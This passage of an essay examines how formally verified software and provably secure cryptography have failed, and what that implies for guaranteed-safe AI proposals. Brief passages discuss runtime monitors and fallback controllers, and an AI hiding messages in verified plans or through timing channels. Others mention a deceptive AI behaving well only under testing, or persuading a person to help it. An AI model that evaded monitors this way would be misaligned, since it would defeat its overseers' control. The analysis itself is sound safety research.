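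Some assumptions are also much easier to check than others. An engineer can test the claim "no instruction takes more than six cycles" against the hardware and correct it if it is wrong. No test can confirm that "the trace contains everything an attacker can observe", because that is a claim about every possible measurement. Researchers extended the constant-time model to cover mispredicted branches, but the extended model still did not cover prefetchers or clock frequencies. The most durable repairs remove an open-ended assumption, as measurement-device-independent protocols do with assumptions about detectors.

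It also matters whether anyone is trying to cause the failure. An ordinary programmer runs into a rare fault in CompCert only by accident, but an attacker can look for one and trigger it every time.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern more systematically in three research prototypes of distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several servers, often with copies of the same data so that the service survives if one server crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent.

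They read the code and specifications, and checked whether each bug they found in one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted writes to disk and produced false error reports. They spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
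|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the verified part to the network and disk (the "shim layer") | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before safely saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when its prover had crashed |

Many of the shim-layer bugs came from small misunderstandings about the operating system. Chapar's protocol relied on a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi was written to receive a client's whole request at once and crashed when a request arrived in pieces. The first proof about SSH had a similar gap, since its model did not include partly delivered packets.

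Two of the tool bugs together would have made IronFleet's build tool accept any program, including one that asserted something false. The package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool read a line reporting no errors and stopped before the next line, which reported the crash.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the problem in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the server's code to disable its protection against duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because their definition of correctness did not require each request to take effect exactly once. They added a comment to make this clear.

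Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols, but one crash occurred in code generated from verified code. If a Verdi server had missed more than 500,000 requests, a recursive function ran out of memory while listing them. The proof did not cover memory use, so the theorem was still true.

They suggest that the record is clean because a verified component can violate a proved property only if its programmers make a mistake in the code and a fault in the specification or tools hides that mistake. In unverified code, a single coding mistake is enough to violate the property.

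For comparison, they read a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. Protocol proofs would probably have prevented few of the reported bugs, since only about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample were in the protocols, while 70% were in data storage and management tools.

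Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study cannot show this, but it does support low-effort tests of whatever a proof relies on and does not cover, since the team's own test tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of these tests give the verifier a program that it should reject. A similar test on libcrux could have revealed that F\* was accepting some modules without fully checking them.

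### Why the cases give no failure rate

The eight cases don't give a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of systems that could have failed. They are only some of the failures, and they could have come from ten proved systems or ten thousand, since nobody has a complete list. These cases became known largely because something interesting went wrong, but failures in obscure products may never have come to light.

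Counting the failures is hard too. A single fault in Lean's runtime affected every program that relied on it, while some of libcrux's faults affected only one type of processor. The number of known bugs also depends on how hard people look. Lean's kernel seemed much more reliable before AI models began helping people search it for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues avoided some of this bias by searching whole systems, but they studied only three prototypes and could not count the bugs they missed.

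We learn more about what proofs achieve by comparing systems under similar conditions. The Csmith tests of compilers and seL4's defect record are good evidence that proofs prevent the errors they cover, but this evidence does not give a probability that the next proved system will be safe.

### When the mathematics fails

None of the eight failures happened because someone overcame the mathematical difficulty a proof relied on, although that can happen. An attack in 2025 exploited the difference between an idealised hash function and a real one, and another in 2026 showed that a mathematical problem was easier than its users had believed.

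The 2025 attack concerned Fiat–Shamir, a widely used method for producing proofs that a computer has done a calculation correctly. In the original, interactive form, a prover claims a result and a verifier tests it at a random point. If a false result would pass at only a few of an enormous number of points, it will almost certainly fail the test. In Fiat–Shamir, the prover instead calculates the test point by applying a hash function to the claim and the other data already sent. The usual security argument uses the random oracle model, which assumes that everyone can only query the hash function and cannot make use of its code.

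A real hash function is a short program, so another program can contain it. Cryptography Engineering (2025), a blog by the cryptographer Matthew Green, discusses how Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this fact to prove false statements. In simplified form, suppose the prover claims that a program outputs the polynomial g(x):

1. The attacker writes the program so that, when it runs, it calculates the hash and learns the test point r.
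2. The program then outputs f(x) = g(x) + (x − r), which differs from the claimed result.
3. The verifier compares f and g at r. Since r − r = 0, they agree there, and the false claim passes.

In the random oracle model, no program can contain the hash, so this trick is impossible. The theorem still holds for the ideal hash, but it does not imply that every proof made with a real hash is sound.

The practical danger is less clear. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) described a "glaring security issue" for blockchains and other systems. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* expected no practical attacks, because the construction was still "highly contrived". An attacker who can choose the program has a much better chance of proving a false claim about it than one who must use someone else's. RSA-OAEP's proof also uses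 the random oracle model, but Manger's attack worked in a completely different way.

### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. It used a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Its private key is a small table of polynomials, B, and its public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is a rearranged version of B. Roughly, Q reveals the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them, but not their directions. Recovering B, or another table that gives the same Q, is a form of the *lattice isomorphism problem*.

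van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a suitable hidden symmetry of the lattice could halve the number of security bits. They knew of no such symmetry that an attacker could find, so their work did not affect HAWK at the time. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to get one from the public key. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack:

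1. Let τ be the operation that changes the sign of every odd power in a polynomial. For example, it turns 3 + 5z into 3 − 5z.
2. Define V = B⁻¹ × τ(B). The attacker does not know B, but V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients depend only on the public key Q.
3. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
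4. The attacker finds the shortest vectors, identifies V, and uses it to calculate a key that can forge signatures.

For HAWK-512, the smaller version intended for real use, this reduced the estimated work for an attack from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108, a factor of about four trillion, but the attack is still impractical. Straznickas and Weis did recover complete keys for HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had published as a target. According to The Hacker News (2026), this should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

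HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after the announcement. Doubling its parameters would have restored its strength, but HAWK would have lost the efficiency that made it attractive. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the design was less secure than hoped, but the underlying mathematics had not failed. He added that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

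HAWK had a security proof, but the proof did not justify its key sizes. *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) proved that anyone who can forge signatures can solve a problem called omSVP, which involves finding one more short vector. In 2024, researchers found an easy solution to the original version of omSVP, and the designers changed the definition so that this solution no longer counted. They acknowledged that, at HAWK's chosen sizes, even the new problem "can be efficiently solved". Larger keys would have avoided this, but the designers chose to rely on how much computation attacks are known to require.

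Their theorem is therefore still true. The 2026 attack refuted a separate estimate of how hard it was to recover a key. The designers had disclosed the risk. The US standards agency NIST had also warned about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", in a remark quoted in pqc-forum's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

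Inspection could reveal a faulty detector or compiler, but no inspection of the product would reveal this kind of failure, because even a perfect implementation would have had the weakness.

### Fetzer's argument

Critics have long argued that the word "proof" is misleading for real computers. The philosopher James Fetzer gave a general version of the argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 1988. In outline:

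1. A mathematical proof can establish facts about abstract objects, such as a program considered as a set of rules.
2. When a physical computer runs a program, what happens depends on causes such as voltages, temperature and worn components.
3. Only observation can show that a physical machine behaves like the abstract one, and observation never gives certainty.
4. Therefore, no proof can guarantee how a program will perform on a physical machine.

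Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal, saying that Fetzer's article misrepresented the practice and goals of verification. Verification researchers could accept his conclusion, since they had reasons for doing proofs other than certainty about physical machines. Murray and van Oorschot draw almost the same distinction as Fetzer but still regard proofs as useful, and seL4's developers list the physical assumptions for users to check.

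Fetzer is right that a proof concerns a model rather than the physical machine, as blinded photon detectors illustrate. But this is true of every physical machine, so it doesn't help an engineer decide which proofs to trust. It applies equally to the assumption that quantum theory is true, which no attack on QKD has challenged, and to CompCert's incomplete rule for register 0, which was wrong for years. Calculations that a bridge will hold also concern a model of the bridge, and engineers still use them.

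The record of CompCert and seL4 on actual processors suggests that we can learn a fair amount about real machines from theorems about models, which makes Fetzer's argument less damaging. His distinction also does not account for failures within the mathematics itself, such as the faulty Sancus proof and the contradictions that Lean accepted.

### Koblitz and Menezes on provable security

In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron and would prefer cryptographers to speak of "arguments" instead. They think outsiders who hear "proof" expect complete certainty, or assume that only specialists may question it. A proof can then discourage the further study that would reveal a weakness.

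They point to incomplete protocol descriptions, unrealistic models of attackers, weak assumptions and errors in the proofs themselves. One of their examples is Bluetooth pairing. Each device sends the other a point with two coordinates, x and y, and combines the point it receives with its own secret number to calculate a shared key. Both devices then show a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this method was secure.

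Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it. Their attacker sits between the devices and changes both y coordinates to 0. The six-digit number depends on the x coordinates but not on y, so the owner sees matching numbers. If both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices calculate a key of 0, which the attacker knows. In his proof, Lindell had treated each point as a single object and calculated the six-digit number from all of it. In that version, the numbers would almost certainly have differed.

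Koblitz and Menezes also describe a case in which a proof seems to have made a design worse. Hugo Krawczyk removed a check on public keys from a key-exchange protocol because his proof did not appear to need it. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to the attack that the check had prevented. HAWK later had a related problem because its verification program hardly checked the public keys it received. This allowed Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, to refute a claim about HAWK's resistance to attackers who choose their own public keys.

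Cryptographers have defended their proofs. Oded Goldreich answered an earlier paper by Koblitz and Menezes with *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), accusing them of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding the field. Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject such proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes quote him with approval, and they accept that proofs impose discipline, exclude some attacks and can expose weak points in a design.

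The cases support much of the complaint about language. For example, Bellare and colleagues made an overconfident promise to SSH programmers. Calling their proof an argument might have encouraged more caution, but it would not have revealed what the model left out. The remedy for both SSH and OAEP was a better proof.

HAWK is a difficult example for both defenders and critics of provable security. Its proof did not support its key sizes, much as critics would expect. But the key sizes were based on traditional attempts to break the scheme, which critics consider a sounder basis for confidence, and the cryptanalysts who made those attempts had missed the symmetry. According to Cryptography Engineering (2026), the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

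## What the cases imply for guaranteed AI safety

Researchers who want mathematical guarantees for AI disagree about how strong those guarantees can be. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) hope for proofs that would hold against any adversary, however intelligent. A year later, both joined a larger group that proposed more modest guarantees, which hold relative to a mathematical description of the world and can leave a small probability of harm. The failures in cryptography and verified software are strong evidence against the 2023 proposal. Whether they are equally strong evidence against the later one depends on how people build the description and what happens when it is wrong.

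### Hardware that runs only proved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro start from *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A programmer delivers a program together with a proof that it obeys a stated policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the programmer. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the Metamath proof system written in only 300 lines of Python.

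They would apply this to powerful AI as follows:

1. People write a formal specification of what the AI must and must not do, with AI assistance.
2. AI systems discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets the specification.
3. Hardware everywhere checks each program's proof and refuses to run a program without one.

Tegmark and Omohundro call the equipment in the last step *provably compliant hardware*. It would include the chips that run AI, as well as drones, DNA synthesisers and other machines that an AI could misuse. In their proposal, the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily. Other AI systems would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as code.

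Tegmark and Omohundro compare the hardware's guarantees to laws of physics. In their view, a chip could not run a forbidden program, just as the universe could not contain a perpetual motion machine. They write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

They acknowledge that important parts of this plan do not exist yet. Their open problems include a theory of provably compliant hardware, sensors that provably detect every physically possible form of tampering, and chips that inspectors can check for hidden flaws. One such flaw is a tiny capacitor that a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a back door. They cite Intel's SGX as an existing step towards secure hardware, but researchers have since extracted its attestation keys.

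### What Gödel's completeness theorem shows

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing less than proof will do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Even the largest computer has only finitely many states.
3. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
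4. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

In logic, a model of some axioms is any mathematical structure in which they are all true. Suppose the axioms state only that a door opens when, and only when, someone enters the correct code. They are not enough to prove that only Alice can open the door. The theorem then implies that the axioms have a model in which someone else can open it, for example because Bob also knows the code. In the actual building, Alice may have told nobody the code, a fact the axioms leave out. If no proof exists, the description allows a violation, but that violation may or may not be possible in reality.

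The second step of the argument closes this gap for a digital machine with a complete description. If the axioms specify what the machine does in every state and for every input, then each safety property either holds in all of the machine's runs or fails in at least one. For example, an engineer could prove that a keypad lock opens for only one four-digit code by trying all 10,000.

Even when a proof must exist, it may be too long for anyone to find. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers avoid this problem by designing systems that have short proofs, as seL4's developers did, and Tegmark and Omohundro want all critical systems designed this way.

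Even when a violation must exist, it may be too hard to find. Suppose a computer stores a 256-bit hash of a password and admits anyone whose input has the same hash. There are so many possible inputs that some wrong one almost certainly works, and if one does, nobody can prove that only the right password works. Yet finding a wrong one could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a superintelligence. All public-key encryption is similar. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, so the security proofs have to assume that some problem is hard.

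The completeness theorem cannot show whether the axioms are true of a physical device, which is the most important question. The premise about finitely many states concerns the device's digital description, which leaves out the electrical effects that Row-hammer exploits. The comparison with laws of physics fails for the same reason, because a theorem, unlike a law of physics, constrains a chip only if its designers described it correctly. Neither Hertzbleed nor the attack that blinded the detectors in quantum key distribution broke a physical law.

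### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

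Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rain and the position of the gates affect the water level. The specification might require that the chance of water overtopping the dam in any year be below one in a million. The verifier approves a plan for the gates only if it can prove from the world model that the plan meets this requirement.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She distinguishes several types of guarantee:

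- **A yes-or-no proof**, for example that two subsystems never operate at the same time.
- **A proved bound**, for example that the chance of a part getting hotter than 15°C is at most 1%.
- **A proof of convergence**, which shows that an estimate of the risk will eventually settle on a correct bound if the computer runs for long enough. Users cannot be sure how accurate the estimate is when they stop.

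Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide safety guarantees for AI. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers can therefore make bridges much safer even with imperfect models of how they behave. However, they do not usually have to defend a bridge against an intelligent opponent who has studied their calculations.

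Ammann limits the proposal further, to AI systems that could cause large-scale harm but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles from inside a computer. She thinks the approach suits fields with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, better than problems that depend on the actions of individual people. She does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, and she states that it does not promise "100% safety". These limits make the proposal much easier to defend than a guarantee against any superintelligence.

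### The argument from precedent

The failures in earlier fields suggest an argument against both proposals:

1. A guarantee about an AI system holds of a model of that system and its surroundings.
2. The models behind earlier guarantees omitted things that attackers could exploit.
3. A more capable attacker finds more omissions.
4. Therefore, a very capable AI will probably find a way around its guarantee.

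Ammann accepts the first premise. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom she quotes at length, illustrates it with the Perseverance Mars landing. The engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. Dickson also argues that a useful world model would need detailed data about the initial state of the world, and that it is hard to confirm that a physical machine matches the one in the proof. He objects to strong guarantees about physical outcomes, but would find it much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates.

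Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use. He likes formal verification and wants AI researchers to use it among other methods, but thinks many papers overclaim. In his view, a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

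Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can verify large AI models themselves. Even a small one has billions of parameters, far more than current tools can usefully handle. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task but make the results irrelevant. For example, a computer using rounded numbers typically calculates (10^20 + 1) − 10^20 as 0, because rounding 10^20 + 1 drops the 1.

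Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this difficulty by not verifying the network. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people would still have a reason to run neural networks. The failures of proved systems have little bearing on that objection, which concerns competition between AI developers.

The cases support the second premise only for the systems they describe. They don't establish a failure rate, and some omissions are more serious than others. The Hertzbleed attack relied on a special property of SIKE to recover keys, and the cache fault in verified seL4 kernels caused crashes rather than theft of secrets. Some repairs also removed an entire class of attacks, as measurement-device-independent protocols did for attacks on detectors.

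The third premise became more credible in 2026, when AI models helped people find soundness bugs in Lean and a serious weakness in HAWK. However, defenders can use the same models to search for omissions before they deploy a system. To exploit an omission, an attacker must also be able to reach it. Eve could shine a laser into Bob's detector because she controlled the fibre that led to it. An AI that can only submit plans to a verifier lacks that kind of access, though it might persuade a person to help it.

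The argument is therefore strong against a promise of absolute safety, because a single reachable omission breaks such a promise. When applied to a limited guarantee, the argument shows that the real risk is higher than the proved risk. Whether the guarantee is still worth having depends on the size of that difference.

### How model error changes a proved bound

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that their calculation is wrong can matter much more than the result. The same reasoning applies to a proved bound:

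P(failure) = P(model right) × P(failure if right) + P(model wrong) × P(failure if wrong)

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. The engineers think there is a 2% chance that the world model is wrong in some important way, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is at most:

0.98 × 0.000000001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

This is one in 500, or two million times the proved bound. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so a stronger proof barely changes it:

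| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500 |
| Prove a bound of one in a trillion instead | 1 in 500 |
| Reduce the chance of a wrong model to 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Add a monitor that prevents 90% of the disasters a wrong model would cause | 1 in 5,000 |
| Face an adversary that always exploits a wrong model | 1 in 50 |

The proof may still be worth having. Without the proof, if the system had a 1% chance of causing a disaster even when the model was right, the overall risk would be about one in 85. The proof would therefore make the system about six times as safe.

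Sharing a model among many systems also makes them more likely to fail together. Suppose 100 power stations each have a one in 500 risk of disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. If the stations share a model, that chance is only about 2%, but about ten stations will fail if the model is wrong. The expected number of disasters is 0.2 in both cases, but ten failures at once could be much harder to recover from than ten over many years.

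The figures of 2% and 10% are invented, and we cannot estimate real ones from the history of proved systems. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to use several world models, weighted by probability, so a guarantee can account for some doubt about which model is right, but not for possibilities that nobody has thought of. In this example, the engineers could keep the overall risk near one in a billion only if the chance of a wrong model were about one in 100 million, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence.

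### Models that allow more than can happen

Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be a *sound over-approximation*, which allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. The model then doesn't need to predict exactly what will happen, because anything an engineer proves about all the behaviours it allows is also true of the real system.

For example, a warehouse cart travels at 3 metres per second. Its brakes vary, so the model allows any deceleration from 2 to 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so it is at most 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres. If the cart always brakes when a person is 2.5 metres ahead, it will stop in time, so the engineer does not need to know the exact deceleration.

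This answers Dickson's objection that a guarantee needs complete data about initial conditions. But the guarantee fails if the real value falls outside the range. On a wet floor, the deceleration might be only 1 metre per second squared, and the cart would need 4.5 metres to stop. The engineer could allow for decelerations as low as 0.1, but the cart would then have to allow 45 metres for stopping, which would make it useless in most warehouses.

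Over-approximation would have prevented some of the failures in earlier systems. If the designers of Sancus had allowed for instructions of up to eight cycles instead of six, the padding would have covered the seven-cycle one. Measurement-device-independent protocols are an extreme and successful example, because their proofs assume nothing about how the detectors behave.

Over-approximation is much less useful when designers do not know that a quantity matters. The constant-time model assumes that an attacker can see every branch and memory address, which is more than most attackers can see. That did not protect SIKE against Hertzbleed, because the model did not include clock frequency. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model include every effect relevant to safety, and that it over-approximate these effects "if feasible". The cases suggest that the first requirement is harder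 to meet.

The two sides are far apart on DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers that require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of human RNA does. Ammann replies that proving a virus cannot infect people does not require simulating a whole body. One could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any combination might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

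Ammann's approach is far more practical than simulating a person, though she acknowledges that it is beyond current capabilities. It also proves something narrower than "this DNA is safe", because a toxin gene or a crop-killing virus could pass the test. Each of these hazards would need its own specification and model.

### Monitors and backup systems

Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs. If measurements disagree with the world model, a simpler, more cautious system takes over. In one design, the *black-box simplex architecture*, an advanced AI controls the system as long as a backup controller could still return it to safety. The verifier then only has to check a few steps ahead, which is much easier than proving that the AI will always act safely.

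In the warehouse, a monitor could measure the deceleration each time the cart brakes. If the deceleration fell to 1 metre per second squared, the cart could slow to 2 metres per second, at which it would stop within 2 metres. But the monitor would detect the wet floor only when the cart braked, which would be too late if the cart was braking because somebody had stepped in front of it.

Quantum key distribution is a useful test of this idea because monitoring is part of the protocol. The error rate stayed normal during the Singapore attack, but the score that device-independent protocols monitor would have fallen. A theorem connects that score to the danger, and a monitor can be very effective when such a theorem exists. Without such a theorem, an adversary may be able to cause harm while keeping every measurement normal.

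A backup system also cannot undo harm that has already happened. A power station can reduce its output when something seems wrong, but a program cannot make a key secret again after an attacker has read it.

An AI could also hide messages or harmful side effects in a plan that passes the verifier. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only acceptable one. The AI can then choose only whether to submit it, which conveys at most one bit of information. If there were 1,023 acceptable plans, the AI could submit one of them or none, and its choice among these 1,024 options could convey up to 10 bits.

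This calculation assumes that the plan is the AI's only means of communication. If the AI can also choose when to answer, the delay can carry more information, much as the delay before an error message can help an attacker decrypt RSA-OAEP. Designers could close that channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but they would have to anticipate the channel first.

### Extending the proof to hardware and physics

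Tegmark and Omohundro would reduce the gap between what is proved and what the machine does by modelling the machine in more detail. They note that one can approximate any physical system as a computation, and they want researchers to prove limits on the approximation error. For row-hammer, that could mean modelling the electrical behaviour of a memory chip, proving which access patterns can flip bits, and rewriting programs to avoid those patterns.

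The Granite processor shows that this can work for timing measured in whole cycles. Granite's theorem leaves out power consumption. A more detailed model could include it, but that model would be larger, and somebody would have to show that it described the manufactured chip.

The laws of physics are a solid foundation for such models, at least for everyday devices. But an inspector who knew those laws perfectly could not deduce from them whether someone had added a capacitor to a particular chip.

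Dickson asks how to match a proof to a machine. Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication, in which the hardware would confirm that it matches the proof. She accepts that inspectors would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The attacks on SGX show how hard it is to justify that trust when the machine's owner is the potential attacker.

### Imperfect models and the alternatives

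Supporters of guaranteed safety also argue that a guarantee can be useful even if its model is not entirely accurate, as in cryptography and aircraft control. This is clearly true of some past systems. seL4's confidentiality theorem rules out a large class of leaks even though its model ignores timing, and CompCert generated the right code despite the missing rule about register 0.

It is hard to tell beforehand which inaccuracies are harmless. CompCert's oversized stack-frame instruction did no harm only because the assembler, a separate tool, rejected it. An adversary can look for an inaccuracy that no other tool catches.

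Ammann's most general reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the real world, which may be wrong. Developers who rely on tests assume that their AI will behave in use as it did in testing, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a deceptive AI could recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Ammann thinks a formal approach at least makes the assumptions explicit, so outsiders can examine them.

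seL4 supports her argument. Its published assumptions told users which guarantees the cache fault affected. In other systems, such as SSH, the crucial assumption was much harder to find. A world model that covers biology or a power grid could be very long, so making it public would not guarantee that anyone understood it.

Proofs and tests tend to miss different errors, as the study of three verified distributed systems found. Comparing the methods therefore supports using them together, but it doesn't support the claim that a proof gives certainty.

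### What AI changes for defenders and attackers

AI has already removed one of the main practical objections, that proofs took too long to write. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon transform theorem proving. For the October 2026 proofs about 123 open-source libraries, Claude wrote about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines.

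EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes other limits of these theorems besides the 64-megabyte limit on inputs. The theorems cover 239 test programs in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, and show only that each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

A library could still return a wrong answer without breaking any of these guarantees. A phone with an Arm processor runs different machine code, compiled separately from the same source, so the theorem about the RISC-V version does not cover that code.

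Other teams are working on more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux, including its standard C library. He notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. All of these projects check machine code directly, so users do not have to trust a compiler.

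Google DeepMind's project covered more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's own code, as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

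The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which users have to trust. People therefore need to review only those lines, which are about 1/250 the length of the proofs. But errors in them could go unnoticed, as they did in CompCert's descriptions of processors and libcrux's specification of ML-KEM.

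Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Dickson, a critic, had already made much the same prediction. He accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with modelling. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a world model and find surprising consequences of it, while people keep the final say.

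AI also helps attackers. Anthropic (2026) reports on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had told the developers of 680 open-source projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities its models had found. It knew of repairs for only 629, about one in eight, though some of the reports may have been recent. An attacker with similar models could find the same vulnerabilities and exploit them before the developers repair them.

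Ammann sees this as an argument for proofs, because a tool that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, while a proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind helps only defenders. This is true of a finished proof, but an unfinished one can help either side, because the point at which it fails may reveal a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that earlier automated tests had missed, including one in the library libexpat that could make a program write past the end of its memory. Claude also prepared fixes, but attackers could try to prove the same theorem and keep any bugs they found secret.

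### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Progress towards Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has been fastest in software. Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which Tegmark supervised, evaluates how well language models write programs together with Lean proofs that the programs are correct. In May, Yao still described verified code as too expensive for most commercial software. The projects Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Zellic announced in October and November suggest that this is changing quickly.

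However, all of these projects concern ordinary programs, not the neural networks that wrote the proofs. The hardware Tegmark and Omohundro want is much further away. Granite is still a research design, and the commercial enclaves they cited have no proof covering the whole system.

The same projects also fit the more modest programme. Ammann expects the programme's first important uses to include replacing critical software with verified versions and securing power grids, water supplies and hardware. The work on software has begun, but the models behind the 2026 proofs describe processors and operating systems, which people designed and documented. Verifying an AI that manages a water supply would also require a model of pumps, weather and demand, and none of the autumn's projects attempted anything similar.
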